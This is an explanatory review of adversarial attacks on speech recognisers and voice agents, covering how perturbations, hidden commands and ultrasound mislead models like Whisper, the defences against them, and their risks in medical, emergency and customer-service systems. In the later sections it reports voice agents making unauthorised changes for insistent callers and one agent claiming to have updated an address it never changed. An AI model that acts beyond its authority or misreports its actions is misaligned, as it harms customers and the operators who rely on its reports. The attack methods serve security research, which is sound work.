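Varied training data has made recognisers much better at coping with background noise, but it has helped far less against adversarial examples. These are recordings with changes calculated to make a recogniser get them wrong while listeners hear them as before. Such changes can harm a recogniser's accuracy at least as much as noise thousands of times stronger.

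### Random noise and chosen noise

Background noise, such as the sound of a passing bus, does not depend on which recogniser is in use. Tests with such noise measure average-case robustness, which is how accurate a recogniser remains under a typical disturbance of a given strength. An adversarial example tests worst-case robustness, which is how accurate the recogniser remains under the most damaging disturbance of that strength. A recogniser can do well on average and still do very badly in the worst case, because random noise almost never produces the most damaging change.

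Finding that change is an optimisation problem. Let x be the recording, δ the perturbation, ‖δ‖ its size, and f(x) the recogniser's transcript. An untargeted search looks for any wrong transcript:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

A targeted search looks for one particular sentence y′:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) = y′

An untargeted change might make the recogniser transcribe "turn the kitchen lights off now" as gibberish, while a targeted one might make it transcribe the same speech as "unlock the front door". Targeted changes are harder to make because only one transcript counts as success.

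Nobody can solve these problems exactly for a large network, but the mathematics used to train the network gives good approximate answers. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct transcripts more probable. The search keeps the weights fixed and instead adjusts the recording to make the correct transcript less probable or the chosen transcript more probable.

Changes that mislead a recogniser are often about 40 dB weaker than the speech, with one hundredth of its amplitude and one ten-thousandth of its power. On the QuickSIN hearing test, people with normal hearing still recognise half the key words when the background babble is only 2 dB weaker than the speech. That babble has about 6,300 times the power of a 40 dB weaker change.

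A simplified recogniser shows how so little sound can do so much. Suppose its preference for the right word over a wrong one is a weighted sum of the n samples in the recording, Σ wᵢxᵢ. A perturbation then shifts the preference by Σ wᵢδᵢ. With random noise, about half the terms are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. Someone who knows the weights can make every term negative, so that they all add up. For perturbations of equal size,

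effect of the best choice / typical effect of random noise = √n

The two-second command has 32,000 samples, and the square root of that is about 179. Random noise would therefore need about 179 times the amplitude, or 45 dB more, to have the same effect. Real recognisers are not weighted sums, so this is only a rough guide.

Another reason, specific to hearing, is that recognisers learn from whatever helps them predict the transcript, including sound that people don't use. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dompteur* that recognisers typically receive frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, while the human voice lies between about 300 and 5,000 Hz. Recordings also contain sounds too faint for people to hear next to louder ones. Altering those parts of the signal can change what the recogniser uses without changing much of what a listener uses.

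### The first results

Early adversarial examples for speech were untargeted, meaning that they caused errors without producing a chosen transcript. In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who had full access to the neural recogniser DeepSpeech, showed that a slight change to any recording could make the recogniser return any sentence they chose. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) reported in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that people could hear these quiet changes.

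Qin and colleagues tried to hide the change behind the speech itself. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. Their search therefore penalised only the part of the perturbation that rose above the masking threshold:

penalty = average over all frequencies k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

Here p(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k, and θ(k) is the level below which the speech masks it. A perturbation 20 dB below the threshold adds nothing to the penalty, and one 5 dB above it adds 5. The perturbation can therefore be fairly strong wherever the speech is loud, so its total strength is a poor measure of how audible it is. Qin and colleagues made Lingvo, a recurrent recogniser with attention, output every full-sentence target they tried.

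All of these searches must be repeated for each recording, so they are of little use against someone who is still speaking. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for a single perturbation that would work on most recordings. They calculated it from 5,000 clips, again with access to DeepSpeech's weights, then added it to clips not used in the calculation. They counted an attack as successful if the number of edits needed to turn the original transcript into the new one was more than half the original's length.

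The universal perturbation succeeded on 89% of the new clips at about 32 dB below the speech, which Neekhara and colleagues compare to the difference between a person talking and the background of a quiet room. At 42 dB below, it succeeded on 56%. Random noise of the same strength had far less effect. The researchers measured strength by the loudest sample, so their decibels differ somewhat from the signal-to-noise ratios elsewhere.

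Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, removed sound instead of adding it. They split speech into components and discarded the faintest, on the theory that recognisers rely on detail that people ignore. One recogniser transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida, which gave the paper its title. An attacker needs only a few tries at getting a transcript and no access to the model's weights.

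Altering one speech sound, about 31 milliseconds long on average, could also cause errors in transcribing the words after it. In one case, Facebook's Wit service transcribed "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" as "nope".

To find out whether people still understood such speech, Abdullah and colleagues altered parts of a telephone recording about a minute long and had 61 Americans transcribe it. Average accuracy was 98% on the original parts and 90% on the altered ones, a fivefold increase in the error rate. The researchers concluded that the difference was not significant because its p-value, 0.024, was above their threshold of 0.01. It would be significant at the more usual threshold of 0.05.

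The study's separate count by speaker shows a smaller difference, with listeners getting 117 of 122 altered passages right (96%) and 120 of 122 original ones (98%). By both counts, most people understood the altered speech. Nobody asked them whether it sounded the same as the original, so the results don't show that it did.

### Whisper in the worst case

In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) used access to Whisper's weights to test whether its strength in ordinary noise extends to deliberate changes. They used 75 LibriSpeech recordings for the untargeted changes and 17 for the targeted ones. The table gives the WER for the multilingual versions of Whisper and, in the last row, for a transformer trained only on LibriSpeech.

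| Model | Parameters | Unaltered | White noise at 0 dB | Chosen change at 40 dB | Chosen change at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper Base | 74 million | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Whisper Small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper Medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper Large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |
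| SpeechBrain transformer | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |

At every size of Whisper, the chosen change, 40 dB weaker than the speech, did slightly more harm than white noise as strong as the speech, even though the white noise had 10,000 times the power of the change. White noise would therefore have to be a little over 40 dB stronger than the chosen change to do the same harm. That is close to the 45 dB for the simplified recogniser, though the agreement may be partly luck.

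Whisper Small and the SpeechBrain model are fairly close in size. Whisper Small made far fewer errors in white noise (52% compared with 89%), but the two were almost equal when the noise was chosen to mislead them (62% and 63%). Whisper's large and varied training set made it more robust to random noise but gave it almost no extra robustness to chosen noise. Larger models handled both kinds better, but the largest still got a third of the words wrong after a chosen change with a hundredth of the speech's amplitude.

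A similar split appeared in Shah and colleagues' benchmark, where wav2vec 2.0 resisted deliberate attacks better than Whisper despite its weakness in everyday noise.

Targeted changes succeeded on 9 to 14 of the 17 recordings for the multilingual Whisper models and on 13 to 17 for the English-only ones. Olivier and Raj say they counted a change as successful only if it was at least 30 dB weaker than the speech. But the successful changes averaged only 29.5 dB weaker for the medium multilingual model and 26.6 dB weaker for the large one, so they can't have applied that rule throughout. Changes succeeded as often on the large model as on the tiny one, but they had to be about 10 dB stronger.

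Multilingual Whisper can also be attacked through its language detection. Unless the user specifies the language, the model detects it first, and an error there affects the whole transcript. Olivier and Raj made the medium model detect the wrong language with changes 45 dB quieter than the speech. The WER rose above 100% in Armenian and Lithuanian, for which Whisper had little training data, and to 75% or more in several cases in Czech, Danish and Indonesian. A single universal perturbation, about 40 dB quieter than the speech, added 20 to 40 percentage points to the WER in each language tested. Setting the language in advance skips detection and should remove this weakness.

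### Who needs the weights, and what transfers

All these methods except the removal of faint components need the model's weights, which is known as white-box access. OpenAI has published Whisper's weights, but the companies behind most commercial services keep theirs secret. To attack one of those services, an attacker can only calculate a change on an available model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also misleads the commercial model.

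In 2020, a change calculated to mislead one recogniser seemed unlikely to mislead another. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), found that changes calculated from a model's weights almost never transferred, and failed even between two models with the same design, training data and settings. The survey attributes this to small random differences in how graphics processors run the training, which leave each model with slightly different weak points.

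The universal perturbation transferred better than that. At the level where it succeeded on 89% of clips with DeepSpeech, it succeeded on 42% with a recogniser based on WaveNet, a different design. A change that works on thousands of recordings probably depends less on the peculiarities of one model. Neekhara and colleagues also needed only a wrong transcript, not a particular one.

Alterations that remove faint components seem to transfer even better between recognisers. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah and colleagues estimate a 42% to 87% chance that a recording altered to mislead Google's telephone recogniser would also mislead another system, compared with 3% to 31% for recordings altered to mislead DeepSpeech. They counted how many recordings had at least as much distortion as the second system usually needed to be misled, rather than running the recordings through that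 system.

The most recent results are less reassuring for owners of secret models. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a neural network's internal representation of the speech, without adding anything to the waveform, and had a second network build a new recording from it. The idea is that many recognisers share this way of describing speech sounds. They calculated every change on Whisper Small, then gave the recordings to other models.

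| Model | WER on the altered recordings |
|---|---|
| Whisper Small (used for the calculation) | 75.4% |
| Whisper Large | 53.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 42.1% |
| HuBERT | 39.8% |

HuBERT is a self-supervised model similar to wav2vec 2.0. Both use CTC, so the change carried over to designs quite unlike Whisper's. The survey's pessimistic conclusion about transfer between models therefore no longer holds for untargeted changes. These results don't show that an attacker can make a secret model return a chosen sentence. The models tested are also older than the systems that lead the 2026 rankings.

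The method rebuilds the whole recording, so how the altered speech sounds to people is especially important. Liao and colleagues limit unsteadiness in the representation and extra high-frequency energy, as proxies for what a listener would notice. If the rebuilding also made some words harder for people to understand, part of the error rate would come from damaged speech rather than from a weakness specific to machines.

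Most methods still need a separate calculation for every recording, as Shen (2025) notes in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*. But Neekhara and colleagues, and Olivier and Raj, had already found single alterations that distort the transcripts of more than one recording, so Shen goes too far in adding that none can do this effectively. Another earlier example is Muting Whisper, a short sound that makes Whisper write nothing when played before the speech.

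### What listeners were asked

Researchers often call adversarial examples imperceptible, but they have asked listeners very different questions. *SirenAttack* (2019) altered one-word commands, and *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) hid short phrases in other audio. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) used masking to hide its changes. In *PhantomSound* (2023), volunteers pretended to talk to a voice assistant while a perturbation played at various distances.

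| Study | Listeners | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and colleagues | 61 | What do you hear? | 98% right on original speech, 90% on altered |
| *SirenAttack* | Online workers | Which of ten commands is this? | 93.5% right on originals, 92% on altered commands |
| *SirenAttack* | Online workers | Is anything abnormal? | 10.5% called the altered commands noisy |
| *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* | 25 for each of six examples | Which of eight phrases is hidden here? | One or two people right in five of the six |
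| *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* | 25 | Is this clean audio? | Yes for 82% of originals and 36% of altered recordings |
| *PhantomSound* | 20 | Do you hear it, and is it abnormal? | Most heard it at short range, under half found it abnormal |

There is good evidence that people still hear the original words and don't make out the hidden ones. If 25 people each chose from eight phrases, about three would pick the right one by guessing, so one or two correct answers is no better than chance. None of the listeners in the *SirenAttack* study heard the command that the recogniser returned.

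The claim that people notice nothing is much weaker. In the 2023 test with masking, a listener who labelled every recording that didn't sound clean as altered would be right 73% of the time, given equal numbers of original and altered recordings, compared with 50% for guessing. The participants were mostly young and in quiet surroundings, and about two thirds wore headphones, so they were more likely than most people to hear a faint change.

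But people can notice a noise without suspecting an attack, because a faint hiss is normal in recorded sound. The same listeners thought 18% of the untouched recordings weren't clean. In the *SirenAttack* study, only 2.5% of participants thought the noise was in the recording itself, and the others who heard noise presumably blamed their speakers or surroundings.

Olivier and Raj call their changes to Whisper's input nearly imperceptible based on signal-to-noise ratios rather than a listening test. People could hear the changes in Carlini and Wagner's examples, which had similar ratios. Someone listening closely in a quiet room might well hear the changes that misled Whisper, but someone half-listening to a phone in a kitchen probably would not.

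### Defences and what they cost

One defence is to train the recogniser on adversarial examples. For each training recording x with the correct transcript y, a search finds the most damaging small change, and training then adjusts the weights W to reduce the loss L on the changed recording:

minimise over W the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over all δ up to a fixed size

Adversarial training is slow because every training step includes a search, and it prepares the model only for the kind of change the search produces. Liao and colleagues tested four versions of it on Whisper Small. They also tested two programs that process the audio before recognition. WaveGuard transforms the audio, and AudioPure uses a generative model to remove perturbations. The table gives the WER in English.

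| Alteration | No defence | Adversarial training | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% to 5.9% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Standard search on the waveform | 61.1% | 8.1% to 9.8% | 15.5% | 8.4% |
| Search designed for transfer | 78.8% | 30.3% to 39.1% | 55.4% | 42.4% |
| Muting Whisper | 99.5% | 5.9% to 6.1% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Rebuilt speech | 75.4% | 67.2% to 71.3% | 57.0% | 70.9% |

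Adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered speech by about one percentage point, or roughly a fifth. It made the Muting Whisper attack almost harmless but barely helped against rebuilt speech, which doesn't resemble the noise added during training.

The successes in the table were against an attacker who made no allowance for the defence, because Liao and colleagues calculated all the alterations on the undefended model. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and takes it into account when searching for an alteration, is a harder test. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) reports that the vast majority of defences proposed for neural networks have failed this test.

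They proposed a version of randomised smoothing. Software adds random noise to the recording several times, transcribes each noisy copy, and takes a vote on each word. A carefully chosen change loses much of its effect under stronger random noise, because the noisy copies of the altered recording closely resemble those of the original. The drawback is that the recogniser always has to work in noise. In the table, an adaptive attacker tried to make DeepSpeech 2 return a chosen sentence. The last column shows how much quieter than the speech the change was when the attack succeeded.

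| Defence | WER without an attack | Level of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| Light smoothing, model retrained on noise | 11% | 14 dB |
| Light smoothing, no retraining | 17% | 10 dB |
| Heavy smoothing, model retrained on noise | 14% | 8 dB |
| Heavy smoothing, no retraining | 31% | 5 dB |

None of the defences stopped the attack, but they forced it to use louder changes. With heavy smoothing and retraining, the change needed nine times the amplitude, enough for people to hear it clearly. MP3 compression, a simple input transformation, had most of the effect of light smoothing and lowered accuracy by only one point. It did less well against untargeted changes. DeepSpeech 2 failed completely when the change was 25 dB below the speech with no defence, 20 dB below with compression, and 10 to 15 dB below with smoothing.

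Smoothing also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose noisy copies of a recording give an acceptable transcript with probability p. More than half of them will still do so after any change smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p))

where σ is the strength of the added noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If p is 90%, R is 1.28σ. Over the 32,000 samples of a two-second command, the added noise has a total size of about 179σ, so the guarantee covers only changes 43 dB weaker than that noise. Light smoothing noise is itself 10 to 14 dB below the speech. The guarantee therefore begins at 53 to 57 dB below the speech, while the changes that misled Whisper were mostly at 35 to 45 dB. Against those, smoothing has only test results in its favour. Calculating p with confidence also takes thousands of transcriptions of the same recording.

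In the 2022 study, Olivier and Raj found that smoothing cut Whisper Base's WER under attack at 35 dB from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised its WER on unaltered speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. At these rates, smoothing reduces total errors only if more than about one recording in ten is adversarial. A captioning service would make more errors with smoothing, but a system that opens doors might still benefit, because one wrong command could matter more than many small mistakes.

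Eisenhofer and colleagues assumed that no defence can prevent every attack. An attacker who fully controls the sound can always play the command aloud, and a recogniser that rejected it would also reject the owner's commands. They aimed instead to make any successful change audible. Their program, Dompteur, removes the parts of a recording that people cannot hear because of masking, along with frequencies outside the range of the voice, and the recogniser trains on what remains. The attacker can then only make changes that people can hear.

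Eisenhofer and colleagues tested Dompteur against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. The attacks could still succeed, but by the study's measure they added 24 dB of noise on average. In a listening test with 355 people, participants could easily tell these recordings from unaltered speech, and from adversarial examples made for the same recogniser without Dompteur. Accuracy on ordinary speech held up with moderate filtering. With very aggressive filtering, the researchers could find no adversarial examples, but the recogniser also made more mistakes on ordinary speech. The recogniser was an older hybrid of a neural network and a hidden Markov model, so the size of the effect may differ in a transformer.

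## What does the gap put at risk in systems that act on speech?

The harm from a wrong transcript depends on the system that uses it. A voice assistant may unlock a door or send money in response to a command that everyone in the room took for noise. A medical transcript may name a different drug from the one the doctor and patient both heard. An emergency dispatch system may miss a faint call for help that a human operator would have caught.

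Security researchers have concentrated on hidden commands to voice assistants, but by 2023 most of these commands failed on commercial assistants. Ordinary recognition errors now look like the more pressing problem, because companies connect speech systems to software that changes bookings, refills prescriptions and moves money.

### Commands that sound like noise

An adversarial example leaves the original words intelligible to people, whereas listeners should not recognise a hidden command as speech. Several teams produced hidden commands between 2015 and 2019.

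Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, found sounds that worked on all 12 speech and speaker recognition systems they tried, seven of them commercial. The phrases included "open the door" and "pay money". When they played sounds through a loudspeaker one foot from the microphone, seven recognisers transcribed 35 of 39 correctly, though one of the seven succeeded only with less distorted versions. The team left out wake words such as "OK Google", which many assistants must detect before they accept a command.

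They also ran no listening test. Instead, they argued from hearing research that people could not understand the sounds, and dismissed small listening studies as "anecdotes". But how well people understand such sounds depends a great deal on how researchers ask about it.

In *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018), 17 people transcribed 12 sounds that had worked as attacks on the assistant. Three people recognised one command, "turn on light", but nobody recognised any other command or the wake word. Eight found no meaning in any of the sounds, and others wrote down unrelated phrases such as "hands off the yacht".

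In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) suspected that transcription is too hard a test. An earlier study by Nicholas Carlini and others had reported that 0% of listeners heard the messages. Lepori and Firestone recreated that type of sound but gave people two possible answers instead of asking for a transcript. They recruited 100 people online for each experiment, and about three quarters passed the attention checks.

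Someone who knows the answer a fraction k of the time and otherwise guesses will score k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the score minus one. The last column of the table shows the scores corrected this way.

| Question | Right answers | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two clips contains speech? | 70.6% | 41% |
| Does this clip contain speech? | 62.2% | 24% |
| Which word comes next in this phrase? | 67.8% | 36% |
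| What is the answer to this spoken sum? | 64.6% | 29% |

People therefore understood more than the earlier study suggested. Lepori and Firestone point out that a phone owner who makes out only "9-1-1", or just suspects a command, might still step in. But even with this correction, their listeners understood only about three sums in ten, and they labelled 38.5% of the clips played backwards as speech. They also knew that the clips might contain English, so someone cooking dinner with no reason to expect a command would presumably do worse.

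Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, used ultrasound, which people can't hear, to send commands to an Android phone and an Amazon Echo from two to three metres away. The attack exploits the microphone rather than the recogniser, so a recogniser with human-level accuracy would not prevent it. Abdullah and colleagues consider ultrasound easy to filter out.

### From the laboratory to the living room

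Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, repeated several attacks on commercial products. They first sent the sounds as files to the transcription services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, then played them aloud to five assistants. In the hidden-command tests, the microphone was half a metre from the loudspeaker. The table gives successes out of ten.

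| Sound | Google, Amazon, Microsoft services | Google Home, Echo, Siri, Bixby, Cortana |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden commands of the earlier type | 9, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 0, 0, 1 |
| Most successful of the 2019 type | 9, 8, 10 | 2, 3, 0, 0, 2 |
| Music containing a command | 10, 2, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Altered speech that still sounds like speech | 8, 0, 1 | 4, 0, 3, 0, 1 |

Playing the sounds through the air removed most of the threat. Air and loudspeakers weaken fine detail, walls add echoes, and an assistant may filter the sound before recognising it. Greater distance would weaken the signal further.

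Room noise makes hidden commands harder to use, but it also interferes with the owner's commands. When Wang and colleagues played genuine wake commands in white noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, Google's assistant responded to 70%, Siri to 20% and Bixby to none. Noise loud enough to hide an attack may therefore keep the assistant from waking. None of the hidden wake phrases worked in their tests.

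An attacker who doesn't know which model a product uses can try to estimate the model's weak points from the product's answers. According to Wang and colleagues, this takes at least 1,000 queries. Services limit how many queries one user can send, and Apple and Samsung offered no public access to the recognisers in Siri and Bixby.

The last obstacle for an attacker is that someone within earshot may understand the command. Wang and colleagues calculated a standard intelligibility score, from 0 to 1, for some of the sounds. The two types of hidden command in the table scored 0.57 and 0.42, so people might well catch some of the words. A type that scored 0.06 failed on all three services and all five assistants. The sounds that machines still recognised were therefore the ones that people were more likely to understand.

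If nobody is home, an attacker who controls a loudspeaker near the assistant can play an ordinary spoken command. Abdullah and colleagues note that devices have acted on audio from nearby equipment, both in deliberate demonstrations and by accident. The hidden-command results all come from experiments, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often anyone tries them. Assistants have changed since 2023, and their resistance to these sounds may have too.

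### Wrong words in a medical record

An error in a medical transcript can cause harm long after the conversation, because the people who read it usually did not hear the speech. If a recogniser writes "fifty" milligrams instead of "fifteen", the word error rate of a long consultation barely changes, but a pharmacist could dispense more than three times the intended dose. This error is harder to notice than a missing dose, which the pharmacist would ask about.

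Recognisers that fill gaps with fluent text are risky in medical and police work even when their average accuracy is high. Koenecke and colleagues found harmful invented text in Whisper's transcripts of interviews. A false statement about violence or medication could affect a patient's treatment, and in the transcript of a police interview it could become evidence against someone.

In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) describes a case where noise covers the drug's name in the sentence "So the new tablets are bisoprolol, one each morning". A careful listener would ask the caller to repeat the name, but a recogniser might write down a plausible wrong one.

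### A call for help that never reaches the transcript

Emergency dispatch depends on information that a transcript can lose completely. In one of Mangla's scenarios, a ship's radio operator asks for a routine radio check while someone else faintly calls "mayday." The correct response is to acknowledge the distress call and keep other traffic off the channel. In another, a caller reports a gas smell, but the line drops during the address, so the dispatcher should call back before sending a crew. An error in either case could delay help or send it to the wrong place.

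Mangla's test, VoxParity, has 183 scenarios from 14 sectors in which the words stay the same but the voice or background sound changes, and with it the correct action. When Whisper transcribed the calls, it left out 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background events, so a dispatcher who read only the transcripts would have missed them.

Audio language models receive the sound itself, which should help. In September 2026, Mangla tested 28 voice agents (programs that talk to callers and operate other software). When the sound of a call required a protective response, the agents carried out the routine request 41% of the time. On calls without such a warning, they overreacted 12% of the time. The rates for a system that worked only from a transcript were 58% and 15%.

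Better hearing alone would not close this gap. In one test call, a medical monitor beeps while a customer agrees to have the electricity cut off. All four leading agents identified the monitor when asked what they heard, yet three scheduled the disconnection and none placed the protective hold that the rules require. Mangla estimates that, across the whole test, perfect hearing would raise these four agents' score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while perfect decisions would raise it by 0.28.

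On emotional calls, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash acted correctly 40% of the time with no stated rule and 83% of the time when the prompt both described the caller's voice and stated the rule. The description came from the test's design, so a working system that had to describe the voice itself would probably improve less.

The exact rates may be unreliable, because most of the audio was synthetic and only an automatic judge had approved 247 of the 309 scored clips. Its ratings matched people's on only a third of the 61 clips that both had rated. About 20 volunteers who tried the same calls did not share the agents' bias towards the routine request, but they knew that the caller's voice mattered.

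### When a misheard word triggers an action

Mishearing affects the actions of customer-service agents. *τ-Voice* (2026) tests voice agents on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks. Simulated customers phone the agent, and the test checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. The text model GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31% to 51% with clear American speech, and 26% to 38% with varied accents, noise and interruptions.

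Much of that difference may have little to do with speech recognition, because GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't, completed 54% of tasks, only three percentage points more than the best voice agent did with clear speech. Two raters examined 91 failed calls and attributed 26 to the agent's transcription errors and 29 to its logic. Misheard names and email addresses were the main obstacle, even when customers spelled them out, because the agent could not continue without verifying the caller's identity.

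Accents also affected some agents far more than others. On the retail tasks, they lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points, OpenAI's by 11 and Google's by one. The accents were synthetic, so these figures may not hold for real callers.

*Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) advertises OpenAI's May 2026 voice models as able to "take action in real time". Newer agents do score higher. Sierra's *τ-voice* page reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, achieved by xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0. Artificial Analysis gives the same model 52.1% and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 39.8%, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. The two scores for Grok differ by 15 points, which is more than most of the differences between models in the original test.

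*SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of speech more directly by giving an open model, Qwen3-Omni, the same tasks in speech and in text. The model entered a misheard or wrong value in 32% of the spoken runs, compared with 2% of the written ones. Failed database operations rose from 26% with text to 42% with speech.

The harm from a misheard value depends on what the value refers to. A wrong order number usually matches nothing in the database, so the operation fails and the customer only loses time. A wrong amount or delivery address can still be valid, so the software accepts it. If "fifteen" becomes "fifty" in a bank transfer, the database cannot detect the mistake.

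Speech can also affect whether a model acts at all. *From Text to Voice* (2026) examined requests that models handled correctly as text but wrongly as audio. In many cases, the model made the wrong choice about whether to use a tool, rather than just entering a wrong value. Fan and colleagues describe agents that gave in to insistent callers and made changes they had no authority to make. On the τ-Voice tasks, their untrained agent made unauthorised changes in 23% of cases. After training with rewards for successful operations and completed tasks, it did so in 10%. That is a large improvement, but the rate would still be far too high for a bank.

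An agent may also respond to words meant for someone else. In the τ-Voice tests, OpenAI's agent ignored 6% of coughs, murmurs of agreement and remarks to other people, while xAI's ignored 57%. If a caller turns to a partner and says "maybe we should cancel it", the agent should do nothing. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) argues that tests of such cases need proof that the database stayed unchanged.

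### Asking before acting

The simplest safeguard is to read the request back before carrying it out. Confirmation is worth the interruption when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the system misheard, q the chance that the user notices, L the loss from a wrong action, and c the cost of the question. Suppose p is 2% and q is 90%. If turning off the wrong light is five times as annoying as a question, the left side is only 0.09c, and the system should just act. If a wrong transfer is 1,000 times as bad, the left side is 18c, and it should ask.

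*Voice Agents* (2026) describes a commercial service, Yuma, whose agent obtains spoken confirmation before it changes an address or issues a refund. The account comes from the vendor and includes no independent measure of how many mistakes this step prevents. The review also distinguishes requesting an operation from checking its result. One agent in the τ-Voice tests told a customer "I've updated your shipping address" without changing anything, so the final confirmation should come from the database record rather than the agent.

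In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) tested a more selective version. Their program estimates which words a recogniser got wrong because of poor sound, and asks the speaker to repeat only those. It reduced word errors by up to 24% in recordings of meetings and dinner parties. The program was tested only on existing recordings, not in live conversation, where people may tire of the questions.

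The program also raises false alarms. In the CHiME-6 dinner party recordings, about 248 of every 1,000 word pieces were wrong. At a setting where 70% of its warnings were correct, the program flagged about 175 of every 1,000 pieces. About 123 of those were real errors and 52 were not. It missed the other 125 errors.

Asking for confirmation helps against a hidden command if someone is there to hear the question. In an empty house, an attacker who can play a command can also play "yes". A PIN or a prompt on the owner's phone would be safer for doors and payments, though less convenient than speaking.

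### Checking who is speaking

Speaker verification compares a voice with a stored sample of the owner's. Wang and colleagues tested several systems with cloned voices of ten volunteers. An open verification model accepted clones from every method they tried. Siri and Bixby rejected all the clones made from a short sample but accepted up to half of the best ones, which required many recordings of the victim. Alexa checked the speaker only for certain operations, such as purchases.

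Hidden commands can sometimes pass speaker verification too. In 2019, Abdullah and colleagues distorted recordings of people's voices, and Microsoft's speaker recognition services still identified the speakers correctly. Verification also doesn't prevent ordinary transcription errors, so a bank's system can recognise the right customer and still transfer the wrong amount.

A liveness check is meant to distinguish a person from a loudspeaker. The one Wang and colleagues tested let through 26% of replayed commands and 18% of cloned voices, but only 77% of live human speech. If ten of 10,000 commands were replays and the rest were genuine, the check would stop about seven replays and reject about 2,300 genuine commands, or more than 300 for every attack it stopped. Few people would keep using such an assistant to control their lights, though they might accept the check for unlocking a front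 door.

### Comparing two recognisers

A system can send the same sound to a second recogniser and act only if the two agree. The *SoK* survey by Abdullah and colleagues supports this in principle, because changes calculated for one model rarely worked on another. But hidden commands exploit sound processing methods that many recognisers share.

By Wang and colleagues' figures, Amazon's service would have disagreed with Google's on at least eight of the ten music clips, but Microsoft's recognised the command in all ten, as Google's did. For the two kinds of hidden command in the table, any two of the three services would have agreed on most of the sounds. How well the check works therefore depends heavily on which two services a developer compares and on the type of attack.

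Requiring two recognisers to agree would also block some genuine commands. If each gets 2% of words wrong and their errors are independent, both transcribe a six-word command perfectly only 0.98¹² = 78% of the time, so they would disagree on up to 22% of commands. Comparing the intended action instead of the exact words would avoid many of these false alarms. The two recognisers should also have different training data, because models trained on the same transcripts may make the same mistakes.

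### Keeping the audio and a human reviewer

For medical and legal records, the most useful safeguard may be to store the recording with the transcript and link the words to the sound. A reviewer who sees only the text is unlikely to notice a fluent phrase that the system made up. With the audio, a doctor can check a doubtful dose in seconds. The recording also preserves tone, background sounds and other voices that the transcript omits. But voice recordings are sensitive, so a clinic has to protect them and decide when to delete them.

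Careful human review is slow, and a second check may add little. In IBM's experiment with telephone calls, a second check lowered the transcribers' error rates by only 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. Review also can't recover words that nobody can make out, as Loakes's band rehearsal showed. In an emergency there is no time for review, so a human operator has to listen to the call live.

Software could direct reviewers to the doubtful passages, but Parashar and colleagues' program missed many of the errors. When set so that 70% of its warnings were correct, it found 10% to 49% of the errors, depending on the recordings. At a looser setting, where half the warnings were false, it found 37% to 80%. A reviewer who listened only to the flagged passages would still miss at least a fifth of the errors.

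## Can the gap be used to tell people from machines or to keep speech private?

Some websites use distorted speech to keep out automated programs, and some privacy tools alter speech to stop software from transcribing it. Both need speech that people can understand but software can't transcribe. Such speech has become harder to produce because some recognisers now match human listeners in ordinary noise, so designers have turned to adversarial examples and auditory illusions. Most of these designs looked strong when first tested but much weaker against newer models or a simpler attack.

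### Listening puzzles for blind users

A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is a puzzle that a website generates and marks automatically, for example before it lets someone open an account. Most of these puzzles use pictures, so websites offer an audio CAPTCHA for people who can't see them. In the usual kind, the user listens to digits or words in noise and types them. This test relies on distorted speech being easy for people and hard for programs.

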